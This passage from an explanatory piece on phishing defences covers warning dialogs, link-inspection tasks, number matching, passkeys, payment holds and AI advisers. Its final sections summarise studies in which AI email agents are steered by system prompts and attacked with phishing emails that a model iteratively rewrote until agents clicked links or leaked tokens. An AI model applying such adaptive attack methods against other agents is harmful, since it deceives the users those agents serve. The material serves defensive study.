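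Everyone in that experiment saw the dialog many times before its text changed, so it could not show how much repetition had weakened each design. The same team's 2014 follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, added groups that had seen only a few dialogs. It found that repetition did not weaken the two designs in which people had to interact with the text. The rerun by Busse and colleagues gives a less favourable picture of swiping. These percentages, calculated from the counts in their paper, are the shares of people who pressed "No" the first time:

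| Earlier dialogs | Plain, 2014 | Plain, rerun | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

After 20 dialogs, swiping still worked about two and a half times as well as the plain dialog in both studies. But the fall from 55% to 37% in the rerun is unlikely to be due to chance, so people probably get used to swiping too, though more slowly. Their typical response time in the rerun also fell, from 32 seconds to under 5, compared with 2 seconds for the plain dialog.

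These designs suit people who can read easily and control a mouse well. Retyping a name is harder for someone with dyslexia or a hand tremor, and sweeping a cursor over text has no direct equivalent on a phone.

### Making people check a link

A similar check can appear when someone clicks a link in an email. In *URL Inspection Tasks*, Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) had 2,673 people in the United States, Germany and Japan play an employee working through a mailbox. Before a page opened, some of them had to pick the site's domain (the part of a web address that identifies its owner, such as example.com) from a list, highlight it in the address or retype it. If their answer did not match the real destination, they saw a warning. Phishing emails succeeded 74% of the time without a task and 35% with one.

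Two weaker versions help to explain the result. Phishing succeeded 57% of the time when people saw the address again and only had to confirm it, and 61% of the time when they had to drag pieces of the address back into place, which took more effort. The puzzle had only one solution, so it could not reveal that someone expected to arrive at a different site. The other tasks could reveal this, and they helped most with addresses that swapped one letter for a similar one, where phishing's success rate fell from 79% to 17%.

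The tasks depend on people knowing the right address. Someone who believes that example-login.com belongs to the company Example will highlight it correctly and continue to the fake site.

Each task took 7 to 10 seconds. A person who opens 20 links a day would spend about two to three minutes on them, far above Herley's break-even point of one second. If software set tasks only for the most suspicious 1% of links, the time would fall to under two seconds a day. Lain and colleagues also recommend using the tasks sparingly, mainly where security matters most. Another reason for restraint is that people who get used to solving small puzzles before a page opens may find the fake checks in ClickFix attacks less surprising.

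*Restricting the Link* (Petelka, Berens and colleagues, 2025) found that making people wait before they could click a link worked less well against phishing than making them click the real address inside a warning. The 1,320 participants, who thought they were checking for broken links, used a test inbox with warnings beside suspicious links. Some had to wait two to five seconds before they could click. Others could continue only by clicking the address in the warning, an idea from *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (2019). Both measures reduced clicks on phishing links, and combining them worked best.

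The measures also reduced clicks on a genuine link that carried a mistaken warning, so part of the benefit may come from people becoming more cautious about any link with a warning, rather than better at telling good links from bad. People found the delay more restrictive than the other measure, especially when they thought the warning was wrong.

### Showing fewer warnings

Software can also demand less attention by showing fewer warnings, just as a single browser setting could replace many cookie banners. Chrome has an optional setting that warns people before they visit a site without a secure connection. Google (2025) turned it on by default for a small share of users to measure how many warnings it produced. The median user saw fewer than one a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google planned to turn it on for everyone in 2026, in a version that skips private sites such as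 company intranets.

The students in the app store experiment saw 71 warnings in three weeks. At one a week, a Chrome user would take 16 months to see that many, with long gaps in which attention could recover. But Google's figures do not show how people respond to the warnings. Most sites without a secure connection are also harmless, so people could still learn, more slowly, that nothing bad follows a warning.

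### Typing a number instead of tapping "Approve"

Number matching is a defence against attackers who send repeated login requests to a person's phone. The login page shows a number, often two digits, that the person must type into the phone app. Someone who gets an unexpected request cannot approve it by reflex, because the number is on the attacker's screen.

Microsoft estimates that 1% of people accept a simple request on the first try, and this figure can be used to estimate roughly how much number matching helps. If the same 1% responded to a number-matching request by typing a random two-digit number, one request in 10,000 would succeed. An attacker who tried 1,000 people would get 0.1 approvals on average instead of 10. Number matching also defeats an attacker who logs in at the same moment as the user, because the number on the user's screen works only for the user's own request.

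An attacker can defeat number matching by telling the target which number to type. The person who claimed to have breached Uber described posing as IT support on WhatsApp, and a message like that could include the number. A fake login page can automate this by passing the stolen password to the real site and showing the victim the number that appears there. Number matching therefore protects people who approve requests without thinking, but does little for people who believe the request is genuine.

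Users also have to complete the extra step at every legitimate login. It is harder for people who use a screen reader, because they have to hear the number on one device and enter it on another.

### Why a passkey defeats a fake login page

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of linked digital keys. The person does not have to check the web address, because the browser does so at every login:

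1. When someone sets up a passkey at bank.example, their device or password manager creates the pair. It keeps the private key and gives the bank the public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them.
2. At each login, the bank's site sends the browser a new random number.
3. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the address of the site it is actually visiting.
4. The person unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
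5. The device uses the private key to sign the random number together with details of the site's address, and the bank checks the signature with the public key.

A fake page at bank-login.example fails at the third step because no passkey belongs to that address. The attacker can relay a random number from the real bank, but the browser won't use the bank's passkey on the wrong site. Even if the victim had a passkey for the fake site, the bank would reject its signature because it would contain the wrong address and come from the wrong key.

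If the students in the Indiana phishing experiment had used passkeys instead of passwords, they would have had nothing to type into the fake page, however little attention they paid.

Many services that offer passkeys still keep a password or a code sent by text message as a backup. An attacker can use a fake page to tell the user that the passkey has stopped working and ask for the backup instead. The attacker may also persuade a help desk to reset the account, deceiving an employee instead of the account's owner. Services cannot abolish recovery, because people who lose their only device need a way back in.

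Passkeys also don't stop attacks that begin with a real login, such as consent phishing and device code phishing. Malware can still steal the token that keeps someone logged in, and a person who trusts a scammer can log in securely and send the money.

Nearly all the identity attacks Microsoft counted were password guessing, which cannot work on an account without a password. But most of the rest used malware to steal tokens, which a passkey does not prevent. Passkeys could therefore stop nearly all attempts and still fail to prevent many of the attacks that are most likely to succeed.

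### Calling back and holding payments

A simple defence against payment fraud is to confirm any new account details by calling a number the organization already has. The quality of the email or cloned voice then matters much less, because the attacker does not choose who answers the phone. At MacEwan University, a call to the contractor's usual number would probably have exposed the false change of account before the university sent any money.

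If a company changes suppliers' account details ten times a month and confirms each change with a ten-minute phone call to the supplier, the calls take 20 hours a year. But a busy employee may skip the call or dial the number in a fraudulent email. Payment software can help by taking the phone number from existing records and blocking the new account until a second employee has logged the call. An attacker could still get around this by first persuading someone to update the supplier's phone number.

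A holding period requires even less attention from the person making the payment. The bank or employer delays the first transfer to a new account, which gives the victim, a colleague or the real supplier time to notice the fraud. If MacEwan University's payments had still been on hold when the real contractor rang to ask about them, the university could have cancelled them.

Holds work less well against long frauds, because a two-day wait changes little for someone who has trusted the scammer for months. The scammer can also warn the victim to expect a delay and give a false reason for it.

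Holding every first payment to a new payee would mostly delay honest payments. If 1 in 1,000 of these payments is fraudulent, the bank delays 999 genuine ones, including deposits on homes and urgent medical bills, for each fraudulent one. Holding only large or unusual transfers causes less disruption, but fraudsters can ask for several smaller sums instead.

### AI that gives advice

Software can block a message when it is nearly certain that the message is phishing. *APOLLO* (2024) presents a tool that uses a GPT model to detect phishing and write the warning. The paper notes that systems may show less certain cases, such as content with a 60% to 95% probability of being phishing, with a warning and let the user decide. People then have to judge the messages that were hardest for the software to classify, which may well be hard for people too.

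An AI adviser could also follow a conversation and warn the user when something looks wrong. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested five models as advisers in 300 invented conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams. In the scams, the contact lacked the authority they claimed, had no control over the property, could not be verified, or sent the renter to an unauthorized payment or application channel.

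The models received each conversation in up to five stages. At each stage they chose to continue, verify, warn or stop, and named the suspected problem. Any choice except "continue" counted as an intervention. The last column of the table is a calculation that assumes 1 rental conversation in 100 is a scam.

| Model | Intervened in scams | Also named the right problem at that point | Intervened in genuine conversations | Share of interventions that would be justified |
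|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | None made |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 11.7% | 31.7% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 44.6% | 1.7% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 34.2% | 20.0% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 81.3% | 1.7% | 37% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better than the others, and whenever it intervened in a scam, it did so before the contact asked for documents or money. Its false alarm rate is based on one mistake in 60 genuine conversations, and the 95% interval extends to 5%. If the true rate were 5%, only 16% of its interventions would be justified.

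Even when the model intervenes, it may not protect the renter if it misidentifies the problem. When the contact had no control over the property, Claude intervened in 51 of 60 conversations but named this problem first in only 16. A renter who is told that the contact's identity is doubtful might check it, find that the person is real and pay, even though that person has no right to let the flat.

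The contacts followed a fixed script, so they could not answer the model's objections the way a real scammer or AI agent could. No renters took part, so the study measured the models' advice but not whether people would follow it. In the experiment with compromised assistants, people missed three quarters of the attacks even when a dialog interrupted them. Models have improved quickly, and none of the five tested is among the strongest available in late 2026.

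### When the AI assistant is deceived

An email agent can make security decisions without the user, but it can fall for the same tricks. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under ten sets of standing instructions. Each model had to either follow the link or block the email. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing emails when the instructions put security first and 97% when they stressed efficiency.

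With the security-first instructions, the models on average let through 7% of phishing but blocked 57% of genuine mail. Someone who receives 50 genuine emails a day would lose about 28 of them. With the efficiency instructions, the models let through 55% of phishing and blocked 26% of genuine mail.

The models were then told more specifically to focus on whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. With this instruction, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked only 3.8% of genuine mail. But the test favoured this rule, because the two domains matched in 98.4% of the genuine emails. In real mail, a colleague may well share a document or meeting link from another company's site. When Litvak tried 100 genuine emails of this kind, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72.

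Attackers can also satisfy the rule by registering one domain and using it for both the sender and the link. The test included 73 such emails, and GPT-4o-mini caught 30.1% of them. According to the paper's abstract, defences of this type lose up to half their detection rate, but the drop here is closer to two thirds. In nearly all the longer explanations that models gave for letting such emails through, their reasoning followed the rule, but the attacker had made the rule's assumption false.

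Litvak also argues that narrow instructions can harm models that are already good at the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught an average of 94.6% of phishing under the general instructions and 75.4% under one of the narrow ones. But under the general instructions it also blocked 81% of genuine mail. With its best narrow instruction, it caught 90.9% of phishing and blocked 7.1% of genuine mail. This raised its d′, the signal detection measure of how well it distinguishes the two, from about 0.7 to 2.8. The lower catch rate under narrow instructions therefore partly reflects the model blocking mail less indiscriminately.

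Attackers can also adapt to a particular agent. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) had a model write phishing emails, observed how the target agent handled them, and revised the writing instructions to make the emails more effective. The emails could use only persuasion, with no hidden commands or fake system messages. Six agents had caught every phishing email from older public collections and complied with none. After the revisions, four did much worse, while the results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash barely changed.

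The researchers then used what had worked to write one general set of instructions for producing phishing emails, and tested the resulting emails on nine other agents. Four of the agents caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%, by clicking a link, providing information or drafting an unsafe reply. A good score on old phishing emails is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe.

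Emails that seemed to continue ordinary work were the most likely to succeed. In one, a supposed colleague thanked the recipient for an update on a data project and asked for an access token to finish the setup. When Tan and colleagues used appeals to authority and urgency instead, the two agents they tested caught every email, including GPT-5.4, which had previously caught only 25%. Employees may also find an attack harder to recognize when it looks like a routine request than when it looks like an urgent demand from the chief executive.

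The individual results are rough, since many of the percentages are consistent with batches of only about 12 phishing emails. Archiving or ignoring a phishing email counted as detecting it, although an agent may do either without suspecting anything. Nobody lost any data, because the agents only chose actions and drafted replies.

### Limiting the damage

Some defences limit what an attacker gains when a person or an agent eventually makes a mistake. A calendar app can be given access to appointments but not email. An email agent can draft replies without permission to send them, and it cannot leak stored passwords and tokens if it has no access to them. Staff who manage a company's systems can use a separate account for that work, so that a stolen everyday login does not give an attacker access to everything.

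Expected losses show why such limits can achieve more than extra vigilance:

expected loss = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × loss per success

The training in the hospital trial cut the click rate by about an eighth. If losses fall in proportion to clicks, a payment limit that halves the average loss would save four times as much, and it would work even for people who never read a warning. Backups and the ability to cancel a transfer also reduce the harm from a mistake, which makes it more reasonable to skip some prompts.

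Requiring two people to approve a payment makes fraud less likely to succeed, but only if both check the request. Suppose each has a 5% chance of approving a fraudulent request. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both approve is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the second person signs whatever the first has signed, the chance is still 5%.

Narrow permissions can also create new prompts, because an agent has to ask every time it needs something outside its limits. Many users of Claude Code already have rules that avoid such requests. Limits are easier to tolerate when ordinary work stays inside them and the agent asks only before a few serious actions, such as sending files outside the company. If an agent may draft email but not send it, the user still has to approve every draft and may stop reading them after a few hundred harmless ones.
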